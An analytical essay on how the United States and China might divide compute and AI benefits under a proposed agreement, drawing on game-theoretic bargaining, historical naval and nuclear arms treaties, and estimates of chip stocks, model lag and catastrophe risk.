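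### Moving benefits without moving chips

Governments can agree on a simple ratio of chips and adjust the overall split with something else. Suppose equal chip quotas are easiest for A and B to defend at home and would give each half the benefits. B would have to compensate A with something worth at least 0.05 and would be willing to offer as much as 0.35.

States have often bargained this way. Baliga and Sjöström give several examples, including Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. In a compute agreement, the country favoured by the chip ratio could compensate the other. China could offer dependable supplies of critical minerals or better access to its markets, and the United States could offer a share of revenue, access to the best models or lower tariffs.

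The kind of payment matters as much as the amount, because a concession that makes its recipient stronger also raises what the recipient can demand later. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. If A gave B enough chips to raise B's race share from 0.25 to 0.40, for example, B's minimum would rise from 0.15 to 0.27. Medicines and cash would have a weaker effect, though a government can use cash to buy chips. Baliga and Sjöström note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid the trap, provided that each payment shifts power only gradually and the recipient can at least promise to behave until the next one.

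### Why a share of compute is not a share of benefits

An agreement would probably set limits on chips, but governments care about wealth, security and influence, and nobody has an agreed rate for converting chips into any of these.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a side with ten times as much compute does research about 3.2 times as fast. If the two sides divided the benefits in proportion to their research pace, that side would get 76%, compared with 91% if they divided them in proportion to compute.

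The exponent is only an assumption, but the current race also suggests diminishing returns to compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at about eight months, even though the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. This is loose evidence, since China can copy ideas, rent foreign chips and learn from American models.

Running AI systems differs from inventing them because a country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. If AI systems come to do much of the work in an economy, benefits could follow compute much more closely than the square root suggests. A modest difference in growth can become decisive if it lasts. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two started out equal, the American economy would be about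 nine times the size of China's after ten years.

Chips are also only part of what makes AI useful. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the American debate concentrates on chips, frontier models and cloud services, where the United States is strong. It would add raw materials, 6G networks and "edge devices" (phones, vehicles and other machines that run AI themselves), where China can compete much better. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that applications are where China is most likely to dominate, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and could proceed despite objections about lost jobs. China produces more robots, batteries and electricity than the United States, and AI systems that do physical work will need all three.

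Each side could therefore defend a conversion that suits it. American negotiators could cite data centres to argue that China's race share is below a tenth, while Chinese negotiators could cite factories to argue that it is nearer a half. The two sides could disagree about what ratio is fair even if they agreed on every chip count.

### Plan A's shares

According to Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of compute before the deal, China has 8% and the rest of the world has 12%. Under Plan A, the 2040 shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, which shrinks the American lead over China from 10:1 to 1.75:1.

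Outside estimates roughly support the starting figures. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the current ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, though this counts them by location, not ownership.

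China's share is less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to put it at around 11%, measured in electrical power. It assumes a rise to about 15% by 2031 and says this agrees with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project itself. The unit may explain part of the difference from 8%, since less efficient chips use more power for the same computation. The 2040 shares come from a fictional scenario, so no outside data can confirm them.

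The United States would accept this split only if it put the chance of catastrophe in a race at about 25% or higher. This estimate counts only the two rivals, treats compute shares as benefit shares, and assumes a perfectly safe agreement and a racing cost of 0.05. Under the agreement, the American share falls from 91% (80/88) to 64% (35/55).

This is a very crude calculation, and the answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

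| Change to the calculation | Risk of catastrophe at which the United States would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Benefits follow the square root of compute | 18% |
| China starts with 15% of world compute and the United States with 69% | 16% |
| The United States would be certain to win a winner-takes-all race | 31% |
| The deal delays the benefits by ten years, at 3% a year | 43% |
| The United States counts its share of the whole world's compute, 80% against 35% | 50% |
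| A catastrophe would also destroy existing American wealth and lives, worth 1 | 12% |

If American leaders accepted the survey-based figure of 15% that Roussel and colleagues use, they would sign only in the last case, where they fear losing what the country already has as well as what AI might bring.

China would find the agreement much easier to accept. In the same two-party calculation, with a 25% risk of catastrophe, a race is worth only about 0.02 to China, while the agreement would give it 0.36. Almost the entire surplus would therefore go to China, the side that is behind. The Nash solution would instead give the United States about 81% of the two-party total. China would have to compensate the United States for the difference in other ways, or the United States would have to accept a worse bargain than it could get from its position.

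The benefits might be divided quite differently from the chips. Alexander says the AI systems developed under the plan would be available to everyone in the world, so a country could use them without owning many data centres. The large share for the rest of the world also gives other countries a reason to follow the rules, because in return they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the wealth those systems create. Alexander calls bringing these countries in a "nice gesture" and not strictly necessary. But 45% of world compute would be a large concession, and the United States would make most of it, since its own share falls by 45 points while China's rises by 12.

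The plan does preserve a match, but in the compute each country would fall back on if the deal failed. Each country keeps some compute in "cold storage", out of its rivals' reach, and these stocks are divided in the old shares of 80%, 8% and 12%. If the deal collapsed and each side destroyed the other's exposed data centres, the American lead over China would return to 10:1. This is sensible because a government can accept a smaller share while the agreement lasts if it knows that leaving would restore its old position.

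### Does the plan strengthen China too much?

Davidson doubts that the old position would return. He thinks the two governments might well refuse to destroy the data centres, because doing so would wreck both economies. A new race would then begin with the United States ahead by only 1.75:1. Even if the governments did destroy the data centres, China would keep the algorithms that the plan makes public and probably the latest chip technology too. Given China's industrial advantages, he thinks it very plausible that China would end up dominant, and he expects that outcome to produce a global dictatorship.

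He still calls the objection "far from decisive", because he thinks the plan reduces the danger of AI takeover by much more than it raises the danger of Chinese domination. He would like to see variants that change the current balance less.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* implies that no split would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, and Friedman thinks Washington would find these concessions unacceptable. But Beijing would see a variant that preserved a decisive American advantage less as arms control than as "technologically enforced containment".

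In the simple model, that can happen only if governments see little danger in racing, if the agreement itself has serious drawbacks, or if the two sides expect very different outcomes from the race. A large lead alone would not be enough. Friedman gives some reason to think the agreement would have serious drawbacks for China. He says its leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI under an international body with access to their research. A larger quota of chips would not make up for that loss of control, though lighter inspections might.

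The argument that China would welcome an enforced tie depends on China seeing itself as losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, because China may catch up, and even if it does not, its leaders may not believe that a gap of several months is dangerous. One of the plan's authors conceded in a reply that this would significantly weaken the case for China wanting a deal, but added that it would also make the United States more likely to want one, since the side falling behind generally has more reason to settle.

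The reply is half right. If China's race share rises, the United States expects less from a race and will accept a smaller part of the benefits. But China will demand more by the same amount, so the range of splits both would accept shifts without widening. A closer race therefore makes Plan A's split more attractive to the United States and less attractive to China. It improves the chances of a deal on those terms only because China can concede so much in the two-party calculation. The reply also does nothing to reassure American officials who worry about strengthening China while the United States is still well ahead.

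### The proposed 10:1 rule for chip exports

American politicians have already argued about compute ratios, though for export rules rather than a treaty. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The rules that followed in January let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers. AI Frontiers estimated that this could amount to as many as two million chips.

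John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter test, under which officials would approve exports only while total American compute in AI data centres was at least ten times China's. Sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below that. The article in AI Frontiers suggested a slightly looser target of 8:1 or 9:1 and would also limit exported chips to the quality of the best chips China can mass-produce.

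A cap on new purchases and a cap on total stocks would have very different effects over time. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 10. If the United States adds 100 and China buys half as many of the same chips, the totals become 200 and 60, and the ratio falls from 10:1 to 3.3:1. If purchases continued on those terms, the ratio would approach 2:1, close to Plan A's 1.75:1. The January rule would narrow the gap much less, because it covers only an older chip and American companies are buying newer ones. But the example shows how quickly a generous limit on new chips can shrink a large lead in existing ones. Moolenaar's rule avoids this problem because it applies to total stocks.

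But his rule depends on a figure that nobody knows well. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. The rule is also unilateral, because it restricts what American companies sell but not what Chinese companies make. If Huawei's output grew fast enough, the ratio would fall below 10:1, the United States would stop its exports, and Chinese compute would keep growing.

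A treaty could bind Chinese production too, but China would have to agree to the ratio. If each country's share of the benefits equaled its share of compute, 10:1 would give the United States 91%, more than the 85% that B would tolerate in the base example. If benefits followed the square root of compute, the same ratio would give the United States 76%, well inside the range. American negotiators who insisted on 10:1 would have to persuade China that benefits follow the square root, or offer revenue, access to models or other concessions worth at least 6% of the total benefits to bring China up to what it could expect from a race.

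## Did past arms ratios follow the expected result of a race?

Governments have fixed arms ratios by treaty before. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on the relative size of their battle fleets, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles. The naval ratio was fairly close to what a race would have produced. The nuclear limits were unequal at first and later equal, although the United States was always much richer than the Soviet Union.

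### The naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, three countries were planning large numbers of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The United States was building the sixteen that Congress had approved in 1916, and Japan wanted a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had cancelled three ships, hoping the Americans would slow down too. When they did not, the British government reluctantly decided to compete, according to John Maurer's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). The Admiralty's projections showed that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race.

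US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap their unfinished ships and many old ones, start no new capital ships for ten years, and then keep their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Under his plan, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the ratio would reflect existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. A half-built ship counted as half a ship, according to a press report of the time held by the National Library of New Zealand. The United States would give up 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

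Hughes listed the tonnage, so we can estimate what the race would have produced if each country had finished the ships he wanted to cancel.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships kept under the plan (tons) | 501,000 | 604,000 | 300,000 |
| New ships cancelled (tons) | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,000 |
| Total if finished (tons) | 1,119,000 | 776,000 | 589,000 |
| Ratio if finished | 5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
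| Ratio proposed | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Britain would not have stopped at 3.5. Its government expected to build eight to twelve new capital ships if the Americans completed theirs, and twelve ships of the planned size would have given it parity with the United States. The treaty gave Britain the parity it might otherwise have reached through a race it could hardly afford.

The treaty gave Japan a slightly larger share of tonnage than it would have had if it and the United States had finished the ships they were building. Finishing them would have given the United States about 65.5% of the two countries' combined tonnage, and the treaty gave it 62.5%. If tonnage stands for benefits, the treaty was the better bargain for the United States as long as a race would have used up more than 3% of what was at stake. The calculation leaves out eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun, and whatever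 the Americans would have built in response.

American shipyards could have produced a much larger lead, but Congress did not want to pay for one. The US Navy's General Board asked for twice Japan's strength and for fortified bases across the Pacific. Two senators told Elihu Root, an American delegate, that there was no chance Congress would fund the Navy's plans, as Markle (1985) recounts in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*. The race share here depended on what legislators would spend as well as on what industry could build.

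That willingness could have changed if the talks had failed. President Harding wanted to make an offer so generous that, if the other powers refused it, Congress would be persuaded to support his naval programme. In that case, he told a journalist, "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

France wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's, but it had no ships to bargain with because it had no major building programme and could not afford one after the war. France and Italy each ended with 1.75 on the scale that gave Japan 3. Maurer thinks the other three powers would probably have signed without France.

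### The decoded cables

Japan wanted 70% of American strength, which its admirals thought they needed to defeat an American fleet crossing the Pacific. Hughes offered 60%. He could read Japan's diplomatic messages because an American codebreaking unit under Herbert Yardley, nicknamed the Black Chamber, had broken the code.

On 28 November the unit intercepted Tokyo's instructions. The delegates were to press for 10:7 and could fall back to 10:6.5. If that failed, they could accept 10:6, provided Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their fortifications in the Pacific. They were to avoid Hughes's original 10:6 proposal if possible. The final treaty was very close to 10:6 with those two conditions.

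The U.S. Army's history holds that knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the United States in a powerful position. Markle thinks the intercepted Japanese cables mattered less. Hughes had settled on his ratio before the conference and barely moved from it, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was separately reporting that the Japanese government would not back its delegates in an extreme demand. On this reading, the intercepts made it easier for Hughes to keep to his ratio. That could still have mattered a good deal, since a negotiator who did not know Japan's minimum might have settled midway, at 65%.

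Another cable is direct evidence of what Japan expected from a race. On 1 December the head of its delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was then resisting. Kato did not know the Americans were reading his messages, so he was not bluffing them. But he may have been trying to persuade his own government to compromise, which would have given him a reason to make failure sound worse than he expected it to be.

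The ratio was only part of the settlement, because Japan accepted 60% in return for limits on American and British bases. The United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, and Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, while Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without a strong base at the far end, so Japan came out dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States gave up little, since Congress was not going to pay for the bases.

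### Competition moves to other ships

Hughes had also proposed limits for smaller vessels in the same 5:5:3 ratio: 450,000, 450,000 and 270,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons of submarines. The conference could not agree on them because Britain wanted more cruisers than anyone else to protect its empire, and France refused limits on the ships it relied on to offset its weak battle fleet. The navies then competed in cruisers and submarines, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this.

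The powers finally capped these ships in London in 1930. Japan got just under 70% of American tonnage in the smaller classes but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. To soften the lower ratio, the United States promised to finish the last of its heavy cruisers no earlier than 1938, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan would therefore have about 72% of American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, before its share declined.

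Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because commercial planes were too easy to convert. The political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that the limits on battleships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, which mattered far more than battleships in the Pacific war. The treaties had limited the weapon that admirals valued most in 1921 but left open much of the competition that would decide the next war.

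### Why Japan left

The Washington treaty lasted almost fifteen years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Japan demanded equal limits for all three navies, and its delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused.

A change in the expected result of a race does not explain well why Japan left the naval treaties. Japan's prime minister had warned in 1930 that the country could not win a race, and by 1936 American and British leaders were confident that they would win one. The ratio Japan gave up by leaving was probably better than the one it could get by building.

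Japan's politics had changed more than the balance of shipbuilding had. The admirals who had always resented the 60% ratio had driven the treaty's supporters out of influential posts, and after a barely averted military coup, civilian leaders did not dare to overrule them. The navy had come to see the ratio as a measure of national standing. A ruling group that values equal rank for its own sake can reject a beneficial treaty even if it judges the race correctly.

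Racing had also come to look cheaper. In the 1920s most governments thought military spending slowed the economy, but by the mid-1930s they had seen deficit spending restore growth, even when the money went to warships. When racing costs less, every country gains less from a treaty. President Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships, and the end of the treaty would free him to fortify the Pacific islands.

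### From unequal missiles to equal ceilings

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement, like Hughes's plan, was essentially a freeze. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it limited the United States to 1,054 land-based missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. At sea, the United States could go from 656 launch tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to retire older launchers in exchange for the extra tubes.

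The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it had stopped adding launchers in the late 1960s while the Soviet Union was still building, so a race in launchers would have widened the Soviet lead. The United States was competing instead in missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. According to *SALT Treaties*, it had successfully tested these about five years before the Soviet Union did, and the agreement did not limit them. The agreement also left out bombers, in which the United States led. Each side was therefore ahead on at least one count.

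The warhead loophole soon undercut the agreement, because a missile with three warheads still counted as one launcher. To check compliance, the two sides relied on satellite images, which showed how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried.

Unequal limits were hard to defend in Washington. When Congress approved the agreement, Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The main ceilings in later agreements were equal.

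| Agreement | American ceiling | Soviet or Russian ceiling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | about 1,710 launchers | about 2,360 launchers | Five-year term; both sides went on observing it |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 | the same | Never ratified; the United States dropped it in 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | the same | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
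| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | the same | In force from 2011 to February 2026 |

### Why equality was acceptable

When New START was signed, the Russian economy was about a tenth the size of the American one at market exchange rates. The United States would have far outspent Russia in an arms race, yet it agreed to equal ceilings.

It could do so because additional warheads added very little security. Suppose 100 warheads are enough to ruin any country and a tenth of an arsenal would survive the worst possible surprise attack. A country with 1,000 warheads could then still ruin its attacker. With 2,000 it could do so twice over, but it would be hardly any safer, and its rival could still retaliate just as severely.

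The expected result of a nuclear race between these countries was therefore roughly equal security, even if one of them would have ended up with many more weapons. Equal ceilings matched that result and were also easy to explain to a parliament, since neither leader had to defend being second.

Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states most readily give up weapons of low military value, which is why they have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Ceilings on nuclear weapons fit the same rule, because both governments thought a nuclear arsenal indispensable but could give up a surplus of a few hundred warheads without much danger.

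### How New START ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after its original ten years and one five-year extension. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, though without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States apparently never answered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump later called the treaty a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated", the Kyiv Independent reported. Compliance was already in doubt, because Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and the US government thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

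Trump wants the next treaty to include China. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that China refuses because it has only a fraction as many warheads as the US or Russia. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads made sense to American planners while Russia was the only rival of that size, but they now expect to need to deter two such rivals. The balance between the US and Russia had not shifted much, but China's arsenal had grown and the treaty did not cover it.

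A compute agreement between Washington and Beijing could run into the same problem if a third country built enough data centres to matter. China's reason for refusing could also apply to a compute deal. The weaker side may see a freeze at existing numbers as a request to stay weak, and China is about as far behind the United States in compute as it is in warheads.

### What carries over to compute

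Both the naval treaty and SALT I started from existing forces, because the parties could count those more easily than they could agree on the likely result of a race. Both also relied on other concessions to make limits based on that count acceptable. A compute treaty could borrow these methods only in part, because chips differ from weapons in three ways.

**AI chips lose value much faster than battleships did.** Under Hughes's plan, no navy could start replacing a battleship until it was 17 years old, so the fleets of 1921 set the balance for most of the treaty's life. If a new generation of AI chips arrives every two years and each chip does twice the work of its predecessor, then after ten years one new chip would do the work of 32 old ones. A country could match a rival's 100 old chips with three or four new ones. A freeze on today's stock would do little to set the balance by then,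 so negotiators would have to set a ratio for new production.

**Chips have civilian uses.** Governments saved money by scrapping battleships, which made the naval treaty attractive. Japan, for example, had been spending up to a third of its national budget on naval construction. Capping a data centre would cost its owner income. A compute treaty would therefore save much less money, or even lose it, and the case for one would have to rest mainly on avoiding a catastrophe.

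Civilian uses also make it harder to write the rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, whose facilities are visible and serve a narrow purpose. Military and civilian AI often do the same thing on the same machines, so an inspector looking for one has to examine the other too. They conclude that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and reject a total ban on its military use as unworkable, but they list restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify narrower limits. Their second point is more relevant here because a cap on chips does not require anyone to decide which software is military.

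**A lead in compute may be decisive.** Countries could accept equal nuclear ceilings because a thousand extra warheads would not have let one side disarm the other. The leader in compute would not have that reason to give up its surplus if extra compute could let it reach superintelligence first. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, Washington could more easily accept a ratio closer to equal.

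If a treaty capped chips, competition would very probably move to whatever it left out, most obviously algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, roughly as multiple warheads got more out of each missile. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, which would be like tripling the number of warheads on every missile annually. An inspector counting chips cannot see how good the software is, just as satellites in 1972 could not count the warheads inside a missile.

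### How much a few treaties can prove

Nobody knows what the cancelled races would have produced. The figures for 1921 are based on each country finishing its ships, but perhaps none would have. Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the building anyway. Maurer disagrees, and points out that most of the participants expected an agreement that would let the Americans finish their programme. If Berkowitz is right, the ratio matched the result of a race only because the countries would have built little more without the treaty.

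These cases are also a biased sample, because only successful negotiations produce a ratio. Britain twice failed in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the United States, although the American building programme was the same one that Hughes later offered to scrap. The expected result of a race cannot by itself explain why a deal came in 1922 rather than 1919. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman stress that arms agreements are rare. Some, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, restrict only one side and set no ratio.

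The matching claim is also hard to refute. The 1922 treaty fits it fairly well if one counts ships. The nuclear treaties fit only if one counts security instead of weapons, and Japan's exit fits only if one adds national pride. Each adjustment is reasonable, but someone free to choose among them afterwards could make almost any ratio look like a match. Anyone applying the claim to compute should therefore say in advance what the two sides are dividing, whether chips, income or safety from attack.

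## How can governments estimate what a race would yield and cost?

The bargaining range depends on the leader's race share p, the chance q that a race ends in catastrophe, and each side's cost of racing k. That cost includes both wasted money and the danger of sabotage or war, which a government should estimate separately because the evidence for each is so different. As of late 2026, outside analysts can reasonably bound how much compute each country has, but they know much less about what that compute is worth. Estimates of q are mostly personal judgment.

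### Counting compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters, put about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats cluster counts for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Governments can also use customs records to estimate where compute has gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, these records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts compute by owner, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

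A simple count of chips makes China look much stronger than it is. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. But more than half of the Chinese total consisted of chips that American firms had modified for the Chinese market to comply with export controls.

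| Estimate | What it measures | China's share of the two-country total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Performance, by owner, without smuggled or rented chips | about 7% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Performance, by where the chips ended up | 12% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known clusters, by location | 17% |
| CSIS | Number of chips, whatever their quality | 24% |

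Smuggling explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates its scale in two ways. One starts with indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents, and scales that number up to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each probably sells. Combining them gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute.

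Adding that 3% to the 5% that Chinese companies openly own gives about 8% of world compute, the figure Plan A starts from. Epoch AI's full range of smuggling estimates would put China's share between roughly 7% and 13%. If ChinaTalk is right that rented foreign capacity makes up a fifth of China's compute, the middle estimate rises to about 10%.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders notice about a quarter of it, but allows for 10% to 80%. Governments can narrow this range with ordinary trade data. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

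Intelligence agencies may know more, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible count. CSIS warns that China could hide a large cluster's power use within that of an aluminium smelter, and that Americans might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late.

### Who will make the next chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the chips in use today would make up only about a sixth of the total in two years. An estimate of p for a long race therefore depends more on production than on current stocks.

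Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much larger in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about four to one. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's chips amount to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, or 26 to one. Even this may understate Nvidia's lead, because the measure uses each chip's peak speed and Nvidia's better software gets closer to the peak.

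The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar ratio in an earlier analysis. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it considered very generous, and two million in 2026, but still put Huawei's computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and remained far behind Nvidia.

Some forecasts of Chinese output look much higher because they count processor dies rather than the high-bandwidth memory each die needs. SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could produce tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if their most advanced plants made nothing else. But China struggles to make the memory. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

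American export policy could change the forecast faster than Chinese engineering could, so US officials who estimate their race share are partly forecasting their own decisions. *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year if the United States sold them without restriction. The American lead in installed compute would then shrink from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold.

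### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 also performed well below the latest frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

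Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026). That figure appears to come from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI (2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba at 1,449. On this kind of scale, a 54-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 58% of the time.

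A percentage difference between such ratings means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any result. The votes still suggest that many users barely notice the gap. CAISI's benchmarks are more useful to a government worried about cyberattacks or automated research, where small differences on easy questions can hide large ones on hard tasks.

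Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap at six or seven months on hacking. Neither figure measures China's lag, because an open model can come from any country and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

All these comparisons also miss unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that American systems are "at least several months ahead" and that stricter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its forecast deserves more caution than CAISI's test. Seven or eight months is a fair central estimate for released models.

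### From a lead to a share of the benefits

Eight months could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how AI progresses. In one scenario, AI systems speed up their own improvement. In Gan's model, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because each advance makes research faster.

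A rival on the same path but six months behind would be less than halfway along when the leader finished. Copying the leader would narrow this gap, and it accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in the calibration of Gan's model. But a leader whose advantage kept compounding could still expect a much larger share of the benefits than its current lead in model quality suggests.

If the benefits arrive over twenty years, as hospitals, factories and armies learn to use AI, an eight-month delay would cover only about 3% of that period. China's strengths in manufacturing and electricity would then matter more than who first trained a model. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad.

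*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a deliberate Chinese strategy. China would accept models one or two years behind for about a decade while it learned to make its own chips, and would try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and industry.

The evidence that this is working is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue leaves out much of the value of cheap models, because a factory that saves money with a free model pays the model's developer nothing.

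If progress compounds quickly, the amount of compute each country can put into one project also matters. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about five times as much advanced compute as China in 2024. But it imagined a scenario in which China concentrated 10% of the world's compute in a national effort while the largest American project had 15 to 20%, which would reduce the American lead to at most two to one. CSIS likewise thinks concentrated capacity matters more than national totals.

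China has the chips to build larger clusters, but one of its showpiece data centres, in Inner Mongolia, is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The share also depends on timing. The AI Futures Project thinks that rapid progress before about 2028 would favour the United States and that a later surge would favour China, which might by then make good chips of its own. Nobody can calculate the race share from a chip count, but a United States share of 0.8 is plausible if AI soon accelerates its own development, and 0.6 if the gains come slowly through deployment.

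### The chance of catastrophe

The largest survey of AI researchers is three years old. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The averages were higher, roughly 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high answers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

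Prominent individuals have since given higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, which covers more than extinction. People who choose to make such predictions in public may not be typical of experts.

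None of these forecasts estimates q, because a researcher who says 10% may be averaging over a reckless race, a careful one and a treaty. A negotiator needs separate estimates for the race and the agreement. There are no past cases from which to calculate either, and nobody can yet check which forecasters are accurate.

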